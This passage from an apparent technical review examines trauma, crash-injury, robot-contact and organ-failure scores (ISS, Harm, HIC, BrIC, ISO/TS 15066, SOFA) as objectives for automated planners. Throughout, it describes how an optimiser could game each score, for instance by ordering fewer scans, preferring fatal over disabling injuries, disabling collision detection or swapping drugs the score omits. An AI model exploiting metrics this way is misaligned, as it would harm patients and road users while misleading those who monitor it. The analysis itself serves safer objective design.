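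ISS can also give the deadlier of two outcomes the lower score, which would lead an optimiser to choose it. In Russell and colleagues' figures, a single grade 5 injury scores 25 points and has a 20.6% death rate, while injuries of grades 4, 3 and 3 score 34 points and have a 4.3% death rate. A planner minimising ISS would choose the grade 5 injury. These death rates are not adjusted for age, so the true gap could be smaller, but the direction fits a much larger study. *A Trauma Mortality Prediction Model Based on the Anatomic Injury Scale* used data from 702,229 US patients and found that mortality does not rise steadily with ISS, and that ISS predicted death less well than the single worst injury did. Baker and colleagues had found that ISS was the better predictor, explaining 49% of the variance in mortality compared with 25% for the worst injury's grade, but their sample was less than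 a hundredth of the size.

### Injuries that add nothing

Under ISS, a second grade 4 head injury adds nothing to the score, while a sprained ankle adds a point. A driving planner that minimised ISS and already predicted one grade 4 head injury would therefore accept a second to avoid the sprain. NISS fixes this for the three worst injuries by counting them even when they are in the same body region. *A Comprehensive Model for Trauma Research Design* describes a patient with grade 4 injuries to the kidney and liver, a grade 3 bleed around the brain and two lesser injuries. ISS counts only one of the two abdominal injuries and comes to 29, while NISS counts both and comes to 41.

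Neither score counts more than three injuries. Baker and colleagues left out a fourth because including it did not improve their predictions, which is a sensible reason when the aim is forecasting. *The counterintuitive effect of multiple injuries in severity scoring* later found, using larger numbers, that adding a count of all the patient's injuries made NISS a better predictor of death. Once three grade 5 injuries, or a single grade 6, have brought the total to its maximum of 75, an optimiser gets no reward for preventing further harm to that person.

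### Who codes the injury, and from which edition

All of this assumes that the grades are right. Bågenholm, Lundberg and colleagues (2019), in *Injury coding in a national trauma registry*, tested this assumption at a Norwegian trauma centre. Two experts reread every record and scan for all 144 patients for whom the hospital had called out its trauma team in 2015, and recoded their injuries. They listed 766 injuries, compared with 582 in the registry. Even after they set aside missing minor injuries that could not affect the score, the registry's codes fully matched theirs for only 43% of patients, and ISS changed for 36%.

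Head injuries are a particular problem. *Inter-rater reliability of the Abbreviated Injury Scale scores* (Gunning, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2022) compared how coders in Utrecht, Newcastle in Australia, and Seattle scored the same 150 cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.62 to 0.85 within centres and 0.59 to 0.70 between them. The Utrecht coders gave grade 4 or higher to 92 patients on average, compared with 70 for the other coders. A program that chose a hospital for each patient could therefore lower its recorded harm by avoiding Utrecht.

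*Excellent agreement of Norwegian trauma registry data* reports a more encouraging audit, which compared registry entries with patient records and found average agreement of 95.6% across the variables it tested. It describes the registrars as nurses experienced in trauma care, whereas two of the three coders in Bågenholm and colleagues' audit were medical students.

Even better coders cannot grade an injury that no one has found. In the Norwegian audit, the registry gave one patient a grade 6 crush injury and a score of 75. The experts cut this to 22 because there had been no scan, operation or autopsy of the kind the manual requires. *Analysis of risk factors in thoracic trauma patients* calls ISS unsuitable for deciding whom to treat first, because doctors know the full list of injuries only after investigation and surgery. A program that orders scans and is rewarded for lower scores could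 easily exploit this by ordering fewer scans, so that fewer injuries are recorded. Autopsies distort the score upward. Baker and colleagues had autopsy findings for 74% of the people who died and used them for grading whenever they could. Survivors had no autopsy, so some of the link between ISS and death may reflect a more thorough search for injuries in those who died.

Injury codes and grades also change between editions of the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The 2005 edition added more than 400 codes and moved many familiar injuries to a lower grade, according to *Evolution of the Abbreviated Injury Scale* (2018). *Assessment of the effects and limitations of the 1998 to 2008 Abbreviated Injury Scale map* converted the records of 30,569 patients from the older codes to the newer ones. The Injury Severity Score (ISS) changed for 39.1% of the patients, and more than 98% of those changes were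 downward. In *Impact of Adapting the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)-2005 from AIS-1998*, which coded 7,520 patients under both editions, the average head and neck grade fell from 3.40 to 2.94, while the average limb grade fell only from 2.24 to 2.19. A planner using the newer edition would therefore accept more risk to the head to spare a leg than one using the older edition.

*The definition of major trauma* (van Ditshuizen, Sewalt and colleagues, 2021) shows how a new edition can look like a change in care. Their region of the Netherlands switched from the 1998 edition to the 2008 one at the start of 2015. Doctors there, as elsewhere, call an ISS of 16 or more "major trauma". The death rate in that group rose from 13.1% to 20.0% because less dangerous cases now scored below 16. The share of major trauma patients taken directly to the top trauma centre, an official Dutch quality indicator,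 rose from 56% to 70%. With the threshold lowered to 11 to match the new grades, the share was 54%. Any program whose results spanned the switch would have shown the same improvement even if care had not changed.

### The same injury in a different person

ISS does not account for age, which has a large effect on mortality. Among Baker and colleagues' patients with scores of 10 to 19, those aged 70 and over died at more than eight times the rate of those under 50. At scores of 50 and above, age made almost no difference. Baker and colleagues left age out on purpose so that researchers could study it separately, and told anyone comparing two groups to adjust for it. *Novel Trauma Composite Score is a more reliable predictor of mortality* (2021) sets the threshold for severe trauma at an ISS of 16 for adults but 25 for children.

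A planner that minimises ISS does not adjust for age. It would move a crash from a 25-year-old to an 80-year-old if that lowered the score by one point. TRISS partly corrects for this, but its only age step is at 55, so it gives a 56-year-old and a 90-year-old the same age adjustment. It also has no term for prior illness.

The risk of death at a given AIS grade also depends on the body region injured. Rau and colleagues compared Taiwanese patients with the same AIS grade, adjusting for age, sex, prior illness and ISS. A limb injury carried 8.4 times the odds of death of a head or neck injury at grade 4, but 0.3 times the odds at grade 3. The grade 4 estimate is imprecise (95% interval 2.8 to 25), but the difference reverses between grades, so multiplying all limb grades by a constant would not correct the score.

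### Small threats to life that last

The largest omission is disability. *Risk of Permanent Medical Impairment (Rpmi) in Car Crashes* (2015) followed 36,744 car occupants in Sweden who had 61,440 injuries. It counted an injury as a permanent impairment if symptoms remained three years after the crash, and 5,144 injuries met that definition. Arm and leg injuries carried the highest risk of impairment, while the neck had the most diagnoses. Nearly all the impairment came from injuries with little risk of death.

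Grade 1 injuries, mostly neck strains, accounted for about 80% of the lasting impairments in these Swedish insurance records, and grades 1 and 2 together accounted for 95%. A planner that minimizes only the probability of an injury of grade 3 or higher (MAIS3+) would give no weight to these injuries.

These complaints can be serious. *Long-term whiplash-associated disorders, sickness absence, and disability pension following rear-end car crashes* found that about a third of people with long-term neck symptoms or permanent impairment had more than 90 days of sick leave or disability pension in the second year after the crash. Among people with neither, the figures were 8.5% for women and 4.6% for men. Researchers have known about the gap in trauma scores since at least 1986, when Gustafsson, Nygren and Tingvall wrote in *Permanent Medical Impairment Among Road-Traffic Victims and Risk of Serious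 Consequences* that AIS and ISS "cannot describe these risks too well".

ISS gives a neck strain one point and a critical (grade 5) injury 25. Cutting the chance of a critical injury by one percentage point therefore lowers the expected score by 0.25 points, and a planner minimizing that score would accept up to a 25% chance of a neck strain to achieve this, for instance by braking hard and risking being hit from behind. In the Swedish records, about 13% of neck injuries led to lasting impairment, so the planner would accept about a 3% chance of lasting impairment to avoid a 1% chance of a critical injury. Some people would agree to that trade and others would not, but using the formula settles the question without anyone having considered it.

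### Scales for function, cost and police reports

The Functional Capacity Index (FCI) is meant to fill this gap. It rates a person's level of function over the 12 months after a crash from 0 to 100, where 100 is full function. A neck strain or a shattered foot can therefore count for more than a dangerous injury that heals. But problems that appear or persist after the first year don't count, whereas the Swedish assessors waited about three years before calling an impairment permanent. The FCI would give an optimiser no incentive to avoid this late damage. The FCI also depends on the edition of the AIS. The National Academies' *Evaluation and Comparison of Roadside Crash Injury Metrics* (2023) considered the FCI but could not use it because the report's crash records followed the 1998 edition, which has no direct conversion to FCI values.

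That study used the Harm metric instead, which gives each injury an average cost to society, including medical care and lost wages, and adds up all of a person's injuries. Some of its values, in thousands of US dollars, are:

| AIS grade | Head | Chest | Spine | Leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 78 | 45 | 105 | 84 |
| 4 | 180 | 73 | 905 | 124 |
| 5 | 636 | 106 | 1,082 | 211 |
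| 6 | 644 | 644 | 644 | – |
| Unknown | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Harm fixes several faults of ISS. A second grade 4 head injury adds $180,000, a fourth injury counts in full, and dollars, unlike ordinal grades, can be added and averaged. The high spinal values reflect the long-term cost of injuries that people survive.

Those same values create a worse incentive than any in ISS. A grade 5 spinal injury costs $438,000 more than a grade 6 injury, so a planner minimising Harm would choose an injury that is usually fatal over one that leaves a person paralysed. An injury of unknown severity costs $3,000, the same as a minor one, so leaving a serious injury undiagnosed greatly reduces the Harm total. Harm also gives neck strains less weight relative to severe injuries. One grade 5 head injury equals 25 neck strains under ISS but 212 under Harm, because the average of $3,000 per strain hides the minority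 of people who never recover.

The National Academies' prediction models estimate the square root of harm because harm varies so widely. A planner that minimises their output directly can therefore choose the option with the higher expected harm. For example, a guaranteed grade 3 head injury costs $78,000, while a 20% chance of a grade 5 head injury has an expected cost of $127,000. With costs in thousands of dollars, the average square roots are 8.8 and 5.0, so the planner would choose the second option.

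KABCO, the scale on US police crash reports, has five levels, from killed to no apparent injury. It records death, which AIS does not, and it covers huge numbers of crashes that medical coders never see. But a police officer assigns the level at the roadside. Dean and Riexinger, in *Estimating the Contributions of Automatic Emergency Braking and Lane Support Systems*, regard AIS as more reliable because it rests on medical detail. An optimiser trained on KABCO would learn to avoid injuries that look serious at the scene, but a slow internal bleed or a neck that stiffens the next morning might barely reduce its reward.

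### Where the scores work well

Despite these faults, researchers have learned a great deal from ISS scores in trauma registries. In Bågenholm and colleagues' audit, the median score was 9 in both the registry and the experts' rescoring. The average difference was 0.2 points, although a single patient's two scores could differ by about 14 points in either direction. Gunning and colleagues suggest that the head grades may be best used only for large groups.

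More patients will die in a specialist trauma unit than in a general hospital because the unit receives worse injuries. Comparing patients with similar scores and ages removes much of that unfairness. After the Australian state of Victoria reorganised trauma care in 2000, it used an Injury Severity Score above 15 to decide which patients to follow. The adjusted odds of dying in hospital fell by 38% between 2001–02 and 2005–06.

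The remaining faults have known remedies when trauma scores are used to compare groups. Rau and colleagues advise first matching the groups by injured body region, and Aharonson-Daniel and colleagues want registries to publish the grades behind each score. Neither remedy covers a driving planner, whose decisions partly determine which injuries happen and to whom.

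## Head injury criteria in cars and robots

Software can compute the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) for every impact using only the acceleration of a real or simulated dummy's head, whereas trauma scores depend on someone finding and grading each injury. This removes disagreements between the people grading injuries, but HIC does not capture harm that hardly accelerates the head.

### How the formula works

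HIC = maximum of (t₂ − t₁) × Ā²·⁵, where Ā = 1/(t₂ − t₁) × ∫ a(t) dt from t₁ to t₂

Here a(t) is the size of the head's linear acceleration at time t, in multiples of gravity (g). The times t₁ and t₂, in seconds, are the start and end of a window within the impact, and Ā is the average acceleration in that window. The final value is the highest result from any window up to a permitted length.

A head held at a constant 100 g for 15 milliseconds scores 0.015 × 100²·⁵ = 1,500. At 80 g it scores about 859, so cutting the acceleration by a fifth cuts the score by 43%. Because of the exponent, a longer, gentler stop also scores lower for the same change in speed. Acceleration of 50 g for 30 milliseconds changes the head's speed as much as 100 g for 15 milliseconds, but it scores only 530 if the window covers all 30 milliseconds.

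US regulators capped the window at 36 milliseconds in 1986, while some crash tests use 15. A steady 60 g for 36 milliseconds scores 1,004 with the longer window and 418 with the shorter one, so a limit chosen for one version does not suit the other. Because only the highest-scoring window counts, a second, equally hard blow a moment later adds nothing to the score.

### From cadaver heads to a pass mark

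*Development of Improved Injury Criteria* (Kleinberger, Sun and colleagues, 1998) describes the cadaver drop tests behind HIC. The heads landed forehead first on hard, flat surfaces, and the researchers treated a skull fracture as a sign of concussion. The final tolerance curve also used data from animals, clinical research and human volunteers, who underwent longer accelerations without apparent injury. In 1966 the engineer Gadd fitted an index to the curve and considered values above 1,000 dangerous to life. US regulators later made 1,000 the HIC limit for a dummy of a mid-sized man.

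The link to a probability came from a later analysis of 54 laboratory head impacts. The lowest HIC value with a skull fracture was 450, and the highest without one was 2,351. The best-fitting curve was

fracture probability = N[(ln HIC − 6.964) / 0.847],

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 19% at a HIC of 500 and 47% at 1,000, so a car can pass the test with a nearly even chance of a skull fracture. The risk at 999 differs from the risk at 1,001 by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

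A pass mark gives a regulator a rule that a laboratory can enforce, but it works less well as a constraint on an optimiser. In 34 compliance tests of vehicles from 1996 to 1998, the driver dummy's HIC averaged 310, which corresponds to a 7% fracture risk on the curve. A program that minimised a car's weight while keeping HIC below 1,000 could raise that risk to 47% without breaking its constraint. Minimising the fracture probability directly would avoid this, but the objective would then depend on a curve fitted to 54 impacts.

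Researchers had even less evidence for children. Kleinberger and colleagues scaled the adult limit to a one-year-old in three ways. Scaling by head size alone gave 1,344, and also accounting for the stiffness of skull bone gave 138. The third method used tendon strength as a stand-in for the strength of the seams between an infant's skull bones. It gave 659, and they proposed a limit of 660. The highest and lowest estimates differ almost tenfold, so a planner that weighed an infant's head injury against an adult's could reach opposite decisions depending on the scaling method.

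### Rotation of the head

A head spinning about its own centre of gravity has a HIC of zero at any speed, even though rotation can deform nerve fibres enough to stop them working properly. Newman (1980) argued in *Head Injury Criteria in Automotive Crash Testing* that the HIC concept is invalid because no general relationship between head motion and internal injury could be found.

Takhounts, Craig and colleagues (2013), in *Development of Brain Injury Criteria (BrIC)*, proposed a measure of rotation to complement HIC:

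BrIC = √[(ωx/66.25)² + (ωy/56.45)² + (ωz/42.87)²]

The three ω terms are the head's peak rotation speeds, in radians per second, about the front-to-back, side-to-side and vertical axes. Turning the head about the vertical axis at 42.87 radians per second, or nearly seven turns a second, gives a BrIC of 1. Tilting it towards the shoulder at the same speed gives 0.65.

To build BrIC, Takhounts and colleagues took 67 brain injury experiments on monkeys, baboons and miniature pigs, scaled the head motions to human size and ran them through two computer models of the human head to relate brain strain to injury risk. They then chose the critical rotation speeds so that a BrIC of 1 corresponded to a strain with a 50% risk of severe brain injury (AIS 4 or higher). They used the ratios between HIC's risk curves to set the curves for other severities. They listed the lack of human injury data for checking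 the result as one of the main limitations.

In *Comparison of HIC and BrIC Head Injury Risk*, Mueller, MacAlister and colleagues compared both measures with real injuries. They used 138 frontal crash tests in which 40% (moderate overlap) or 25% (small overlap) of the car's width struck a barrier, and looked for similar crashes in US records.

| Risk of a serious head injury (AIS 3 or higher) | Moderate overlap | Small overlap |
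|---|---|---|
| Drivers in real crashes at least as severe as the tests | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Average HIC prediction in the tests | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Average BrIC prediction in the tests | 27% | 32% |

HIC comes closer to the real injury rates but ranks the two crash types in the wrong order. BrIC ranks them correctly but overstates the risk by a factor of about 22 in one and 7 in the other. BrIC would be the better guide for a planner choosing between these two crashes, but it would give head injuries far too much weight in a planner that compares them with chest injuries, where the size of the risk also matters. Only 17 drivers in the real crashes had serious head injuries, so even the ranking is uncertain.

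The tests also show how a design could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Among the small overlap tests, both the lowest HIC value and the highest BrIC value occurred while the head was in contact with an airbag. A program that adjusted airbags to minimise HIC would not penalise a design that cushioned the head but spun it.

*Proposed Reformulation of Brain Injury Criteria (BrIC)* (Demma, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the primate experiments using a computer model of a monkey's head. It found that predicting severe diffuse brain injury requires critical speeds 1.6 to 5.9 times the original ones, depending on how long the rotation lasts. A motion that now scores 1 would score between 0.17 and 0.63. These results suggest that a single new scale factor can't correct BrIC, because the formula doesn't include duration.

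### Whom the dummies represent

Early crash-test dummies represented a mid-sized man, and engineers scaled that design to make a small woman and a large man. Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy Incorporation by Reference* (2025) describes a small female dummy that US frontal crash rules already require, the Hybrid III 5th percentile female, whose size corresponds to the smallest 5% of women. In 1998, Kleinberger and colleagues calculated a HIC limit of 1,113 for this dummy from head size alone, but recommended the male limit of 1,000 because they expected lower bone density to cancel out the difference. They had no data comparing the strength of women's and men's skulls.

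According to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), in comparable crashes involving vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009, women had an 18.3% higher risk of death than men. For front-seat occupants of vehicles from model years 2010 to 2020, the difference was 6.3%. In frontal crashes, women still have higher odds of many moderate or worse injuries, particularly to the legs, but the difference in serious head injuries was not statistically significant. A planner that minimised only HIC and BrIC would therefore miss much of the known disparity, because neither accounts for leg injuries.

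THOR-05F, a newer small female dummy, has a shape and crash response based on women's bodies. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that NHTSA released the dummy's design documents in November 2025. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that carmakers could start buying the dummy before its formal adoption, with use in new-car safety tests expected in 2027 or 2028. The release did not make the dummy mandatory, and the U.S. Department of Transportation said a final rule was still to come.

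The 2026 NHTSA report describes THOR-05F, a small female crash-test dummy that is nearly ready but lacks finished injury criteria. Rear-seat tests broke sensors and damaged parts in the chest of an early version, so engineers redesigned the chest, and the new version came through the same test undamaged. More than 570 further tests raised no concerns about the consistency of readings across units and laboratories. But researchers are still developing the curves that convert those readings into injury risks for the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis and legs. A designer who simulated THOR-05F today could compute the forces on a small woman's body, but would have to choose how much harm each force represents. NHTSA is also studying whether it needs a dummy for a woman of average size.

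### Using a car measure for robots

In the 2000s, roboticists began designing arms that could work beside people without a safety cage, and they chose HIC to measure the danger of a collision. Park, Haddadin and Albu-Schäffer (2011) call it the most widely used injury criterion in robotics.

*Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) reports that two influential early attempts to apply HIC to robots, both from 2004, entered acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. This error multiplies HIC by 9.81²·⁵, or about 300, so a gentle knock appears lethal.

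At a German car-testing centre, Haddadin and colleagues drove a 14 kg robot arm into a crash-test dummy at up to 2 metres per second. All the head, neck and chest measures fell in the lowest quarter of the safest band in European car ratings. The arm also struck a volunteer, at up to 1.5 metres per second on the head and 2.7 on the chest, without causing injury. The team then tested three industrial robots on a simplified dummy head. The largest weighed 2,350 kg and produced HIC values of 135 at 2.9 metres per second and 246 at 3.7. The corresponding probabilities of a serious head injury were 1.2% and 3.6%.

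These values are low because a head that is free to move quickly reaches the speed of the heavy robot that hits it and moves away. Beyond a certain point, extra robot mass therefore makes little difference. In their model, a robot with an effective mass of 17 kg at the point of contact already produces 90% of the greatest possible force. Being hit by an enormous robot at 2 metres per second is much like running into a wall at that speed. Car crash tests usually start at about 10 metres per second, and HIC is mainly meant to separate life-threatening impacts from the rest.

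The risk of injury changes when the head cannot move away. Haddadin and colleagues simulated each robot hitting the upper jaw at 2 metres per second with the head clamped in place. They took 0.66 kilonewtons as the force that breaks the bone.

| Robot's weight | Simulated force on the jaw | Multiple of the fracture force |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 1.2 kN | 1.8 |
| 54 kg | 2.2 kN | 3.3 |
| 235 kg | 5.1 kN | 7.7 |
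| 2,350 kg | 23.6 kN | 36 |

The model is valid only until the bone breaks, so the larger forces don't predict what a jaw would experience. But all four robots exceed the fracture force, and mass now matters a great deal. Even without clamping, a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 metre per second could break some facial bones under the team's cautious assumptions.

HIC does not capture slow crushing. A nearly straight robot arm can push with enormous force while moving very slowly, much as a person can push hard with locked elbows. If it presses a head against a wall, the bone can break while the head barely accelerates and HIC stays close to zero. HIC can also miss cuts, because a blade can go deep without moving the head much. Haddadin and colleagues suggest measuring the energy delivered per unit of area for such wounds. These omissions matter in practice because most robot injuries involved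 clamping, according to a United Auto Workers report they cite.

HIC would also understate the value of collision detection, one of the robot's best safety features. The lightweight arm could detect a collision and react, but the peak of a free impact lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds, too short for the motors to help, so the injury measures were the same with detection on or off. In the simulated slow-clamping case, detection kept the force below the fracture level. A program that minimised HIC plus the time lost to false alarms would therefore switch detection off and lose the protection against crushing. This follows from the test results, but no trained system has been shown to do it.

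Haddadin and colleagues rejected HIC as a measure of robot safety and recommended contact force and chest compression instead. They did not conclude from the robots' low HIC values that the robots were safe. They also thought the existing robot standard was far too strict for blunt impacts. It required a speed of at most 0.25 metres per second, a power of at most 80 watts or a force of at most 150 newtons.

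### Limits based on pain

In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 15066, which limits the force and pressure that a robot may apply to each part of a person's body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that the specification's main source was a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The study tested only slow, sustained contact. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, based on other evidence that tissue tolerates brief loads better.

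A robot's controller needs a speed limit, which it can calculate from the force limit. The specification treats the tissue as a spring of stiffness k between two masses, M for the robot and m for the body part. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring holds an energy of ½μv², where v is the impact speed and μ = Mm/(M + m). A spring under force F holds F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

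v = F / √(μk)

Suppose a body part can tolerate 150 newtons of sustained force and therefore 300 in a brief contact. Let k be 50,000 newtons per metre, M be 6 kg and m be 3 kg. Then μ is 2 kg and the speed limit is 0.95 metres per second. If the body part is pinned against a table, it cannot recoil, so μ rises to the robot's full 6 kg and the sustained limit of 150 newtons applies. The speed limit falls to 0.27 metres per second. Unlike HIC, this calculation treats a trapped hand as more vulnerable than a free one.

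The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main industrial robot standard, incorporated the specification. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits were moved unchanged into an annex of its second part. The revision also stopped calling robots themselves collaborative and now uses the term only for applications, meaning a particular robot with a particular tool and task. The same arm may be safe when it carries foam but dangerous when it carries a knife, so Messick's point about test scores applies here too.

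Engineers tend to build these limits into controllers as constraints. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites one design meant to maximise a robot's performance while obeying ISO/TS 15066, and another that meets the limits through an "energy tank", a running budget for the energy that the controller may release. The advantage of a constraint over a penalty is that no gain in productivity can justify exceeding the pain limit. But a constraint doesn't reward the robot for staying well below the limit. If the force limit were the only safety term, a robot that bumped a worker a hundred times a day at 99% of the permitted force would count as just as safe as one that never touched anyone. A robot can also obey every limit by staying switched off, as Zanella and colleagues point out, so the designer still has to reward useful work.

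The limits are also intended for a narrow setting. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists machines that the first part of the revised standard excludes, including medical robots, service robots that deal with the public and consumer products for the home. A designer who trained a household robot to respect the same pain limits would be applying the Mainz study's measurements of 100 healthy adults to toddlers and frail older people.

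## How treatment enters the organ failure score

SOFA describes patients who are already being treated, unlike the Head Injury Criterion, which describes an impact before any treatment. Many SOFA points depend on which drugs and machines the doctors have chosen, so a program that makes those choices can change the score without making the patient any better or worse. The scoring rules alone make this possible, whether or not any trained program has learned to exploit it.

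### Six organs, 24 points

*The SOFA (Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment) score to describe organ dysfunction/failure* (Vincent, Moreno and colleagues, 1996) presented the score on behalf of a European working group that had met in Versailles two years earlier. *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* (Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues, 2023) recounts the group's principles. Organ failure is a process, so the score had to grade it. Organ function can also change quickly, so staff had to be able to repeat the score at least once a day from a few routine measurements. The group did not include a formula for the risk of death.

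| Organ and measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs: oxygen ratio | Above 400 | 400 or less | 300 or less | 200 or less, with breathing support | 100 or less, with breathing support |
| Blood: platelets (thousands per microlitre) | Above 150 | 150 or less | 100 or less | 50 or less | 20 or less |
| Liver: bilirubin (mg/dL) | Below 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | Above 12 |
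| Circulation: mean arterial pressure (mmHg) or drug dose | 70 or more | Below 70 | Dopamine up to 5, or any dobutamine | Dopamine above 5, or epinephrine or norepinephrine up to 0.1 | Dopamine above 15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine above 0.1 |
| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | Below 6 |
| Kidneys: creatinine (mg/dL) or urine | Below 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or urine below 500 ml a day | Above 5, or urine below 200 ml a day |

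The oxygen ratio is the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the oxygen fraction in the air the patient breathes. The coma scale runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert). Drug doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and a drug counts only if the patient receives it for at least an hour. Doctors normally score each organ on its worst value over 24 hours.

### Points for being treated

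A patient with a mean arterial pressure of 60 and no drug scores 1 for circulation. If a doctor starts norepinephrine at 0.05 and the pressure rises to a safe 75, the patient scores 3. At a dose of 0.15, the score is 4. An untreated patient whose pressure has collapsed to 35 still scores 1.

These rules make sense on a ward chart. A blood pressure of 75 that depends on a drug is a worse sign than the same pressure without one, and the doctor's decision to start the drug is evidence about the patient. Moreno and colleagues note that the variables should ideally be independent of therapy, but that this may not be possible for the heart and lungs. Lambden and colleagues add that counting drugs works well in trials that set a blood pressure target. If both groups must reach the same pressure, the group that needs less norepinephrine probably has the healthier circulation. This argument fails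 for a program that can accept a lower pressure, because the program can improve the score by cutting the dose without improving the circulation.

The size of this incentive depends on the reward. With the weights Raghu and colleagues used, a two-point rise lowers the reward by 0.25, about as much as a drop of 0.8 percentage points in the chance of survival. With the 2022 design's weights, the same rise is equivalent to a drop of 4 points. A drug that prevents kidney failure or death can offset this penalty later, so the penalty alone doesn't determine what a program will learn. But it gives the program a reason not to treat low blood pressure that clinicians reading a chart would not have. MDCalc advises doctors not to let SOFA influence treatment at all, because the score does not show whether a therapy has succeeded.

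The order of the drug doses is also out of date. Guidelines recommended dopamine as the first drug for septic shock until 2008, when they switched to norepinephrine, according to Lee, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Modified cardiovascular SOFA score in sepsis*. Few patients now receive the drugs that score 2, while even a trace of norepinephrine scores 3. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a modified cardiovascular sequential organ failure assessment score*, examined 29,618 intensive care patients with suspected infection. Only 133 of them scored 2 for circulation, and 24.8% of those died in hospital, compared with 11.7% of the patients who scored 3. A program that moved patients from 3 to 2 would earn a reward for putting them in the group with twice the death rate. (The drug needn't be the cause, since the few patients who still receive dopamine or dobutamine may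 have weaker hearts.)

Lee and colleagues tried to fix this with a version based on total vasopressor dose and blood lactate. In their Korean emergency patients, it distinguished those who died from those who survived better than the original circulation score did, with an area under the curve of 0.682 against 0.624. When Hwang and colleagues tested it on the American patients, the advantage almost disappeared (0.667 against 0.663).

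Breathing support, like norepinephrine, can add points to the score. A patient with an oxygen ratio of 90 scores 2 without support and 4 with it, so connecting a ventilator adds two points unless the ratio improves. A machine can also hide lung failure. Moreno and colleagues give the example of a patient with a failing heart on ECMO, which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. That patient's blood oxygen pressure is often above 400, whatever the state of the lungs.

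### Sedation, dialysis and transfusion

Sedation can take an alert patient from 15 on the coma scale to 3. Using the measured value adds four points to the organ failure score for a drug effect that wears off. The usual remedy is to enter an assumed value instead. Lambden and colleagues propose using the last coma score from before the breathing tube went in, or a normal 15 if nobody recorded one. They would restart the assessment 24 hours after the sedative infusion stops.

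Both choices cause problems when the score is used as a reward. If the software uses the charted value, it penalises sedation that a patient on a ventilator may need. If it carries the old value forward, the brain score stays the same for as long as the sedation lasts, and a brain haemorrhage in that time would bring no penalty. A program could then preserve a good score by keeping the patient sedated. Moreno and colleagues also warn that assumed values may not suit fully automated data collection, which a reward requires.

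Dialysis can instead lower the score, because it removes creatinine from the blood. A patient's creatinine can fall from 5.5 mg/dL, worth four points, to 1.8, worth one, while the kidneys remain just as damaged. The urine rule catches some of these cases, because a patient who passes less than 200 ml a day scores four regardless of creatinine. It misses patients who still produce enough urine, and software that uses only creatinine catches none of these cases. Lambden and colleagues suggest that trials consider giving four kidney points to anyone on dialysis.

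Platelet transfusion has a similar effect. Raising a count from 18,000 to 55,000 per microlitre cuts the blood score from 4 to 2, although the patient's own production may not have changed. Lambden and colleagues want to score the lowest count before the transfusion. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, object that this rule may ignore a real effect of the treatment. Both views have merit. More platelets do help a bleeding patient, but a designer who wants the program to restore the body's own function has to follow Lambden and colleagues, while one who wants to prevent bleeding should probably reward that directly.

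### The vasopressin gap

The original score includes only four drugs, dopamine, dobutamine, epinephrine and norepinephrine. It omits vasopressin, which doctors now commonly add in septic shock to keep the norepinephrine dose down. Suppose a patient on norepinephrine at 0.15 receives vasopressin, the doctor cuts the norepinephrine to 0.05, and the blood pressure stays the same. The circulation score falls from 4 to 3. If vasopressin replaces norepinephrine completely, the score falls to 0, the value for a healthy circulation.

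The score's omission of phenylephrine affects more patients than its omission of vasopressin. In Hwang and colleagues' data, 17.9% of patients received phenylephrine, nearly as many as received norepinephrine (18.2%), while 5.4% received vasopressin. A program that decides when to start vasopressin could lower the score by substituting it for a drug the score counts. The program that Raghu and colleagues trained could not, because it chose how much vasopressor to give and not which one.

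Lambden and colleagues proposed in 2019 to convert each drug into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine and score the total. Vasopressin at 0.04 units per minute and phenylephrine at 1.0 each count as 0.1 of norepinephrine. The patient in the example then has a total of 0.15 before and after the change, so the score stays at 4. *Identifying organ dysfunction trajectory-based subphenotypes in critically ill patients with COVID-19* used a conversion of this kind, so published SOFA totals do not all come from the same formula. The conversions also differ. Dopamine at 15 counts as 0.1 in Lambden and colleagues' table but as 0.15 in Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1 and incremental information from cardiovascular scoring*. That difference would be enough to move a patient from 3 points to 4.

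Trials of vasopressors face the same problem. ATHOS-3 tested angiotensin II, which raises blood pressure and which the original score also omits. Lambden and colleagues took part of their conversion table from the ATHOS-3 protocol, but the table has no row for angiotensin II because there is no formal evidence of an equivalent dose. If the drug lets doctors cut norepinephrine from 0.15 to 0.05, the circulation score falls by a point even when every other drug is converted. A better circulation score in the treated group would therefore be partly a result of the formula. Evidence of benefit would have to come from survival or the scores for the other five organs.

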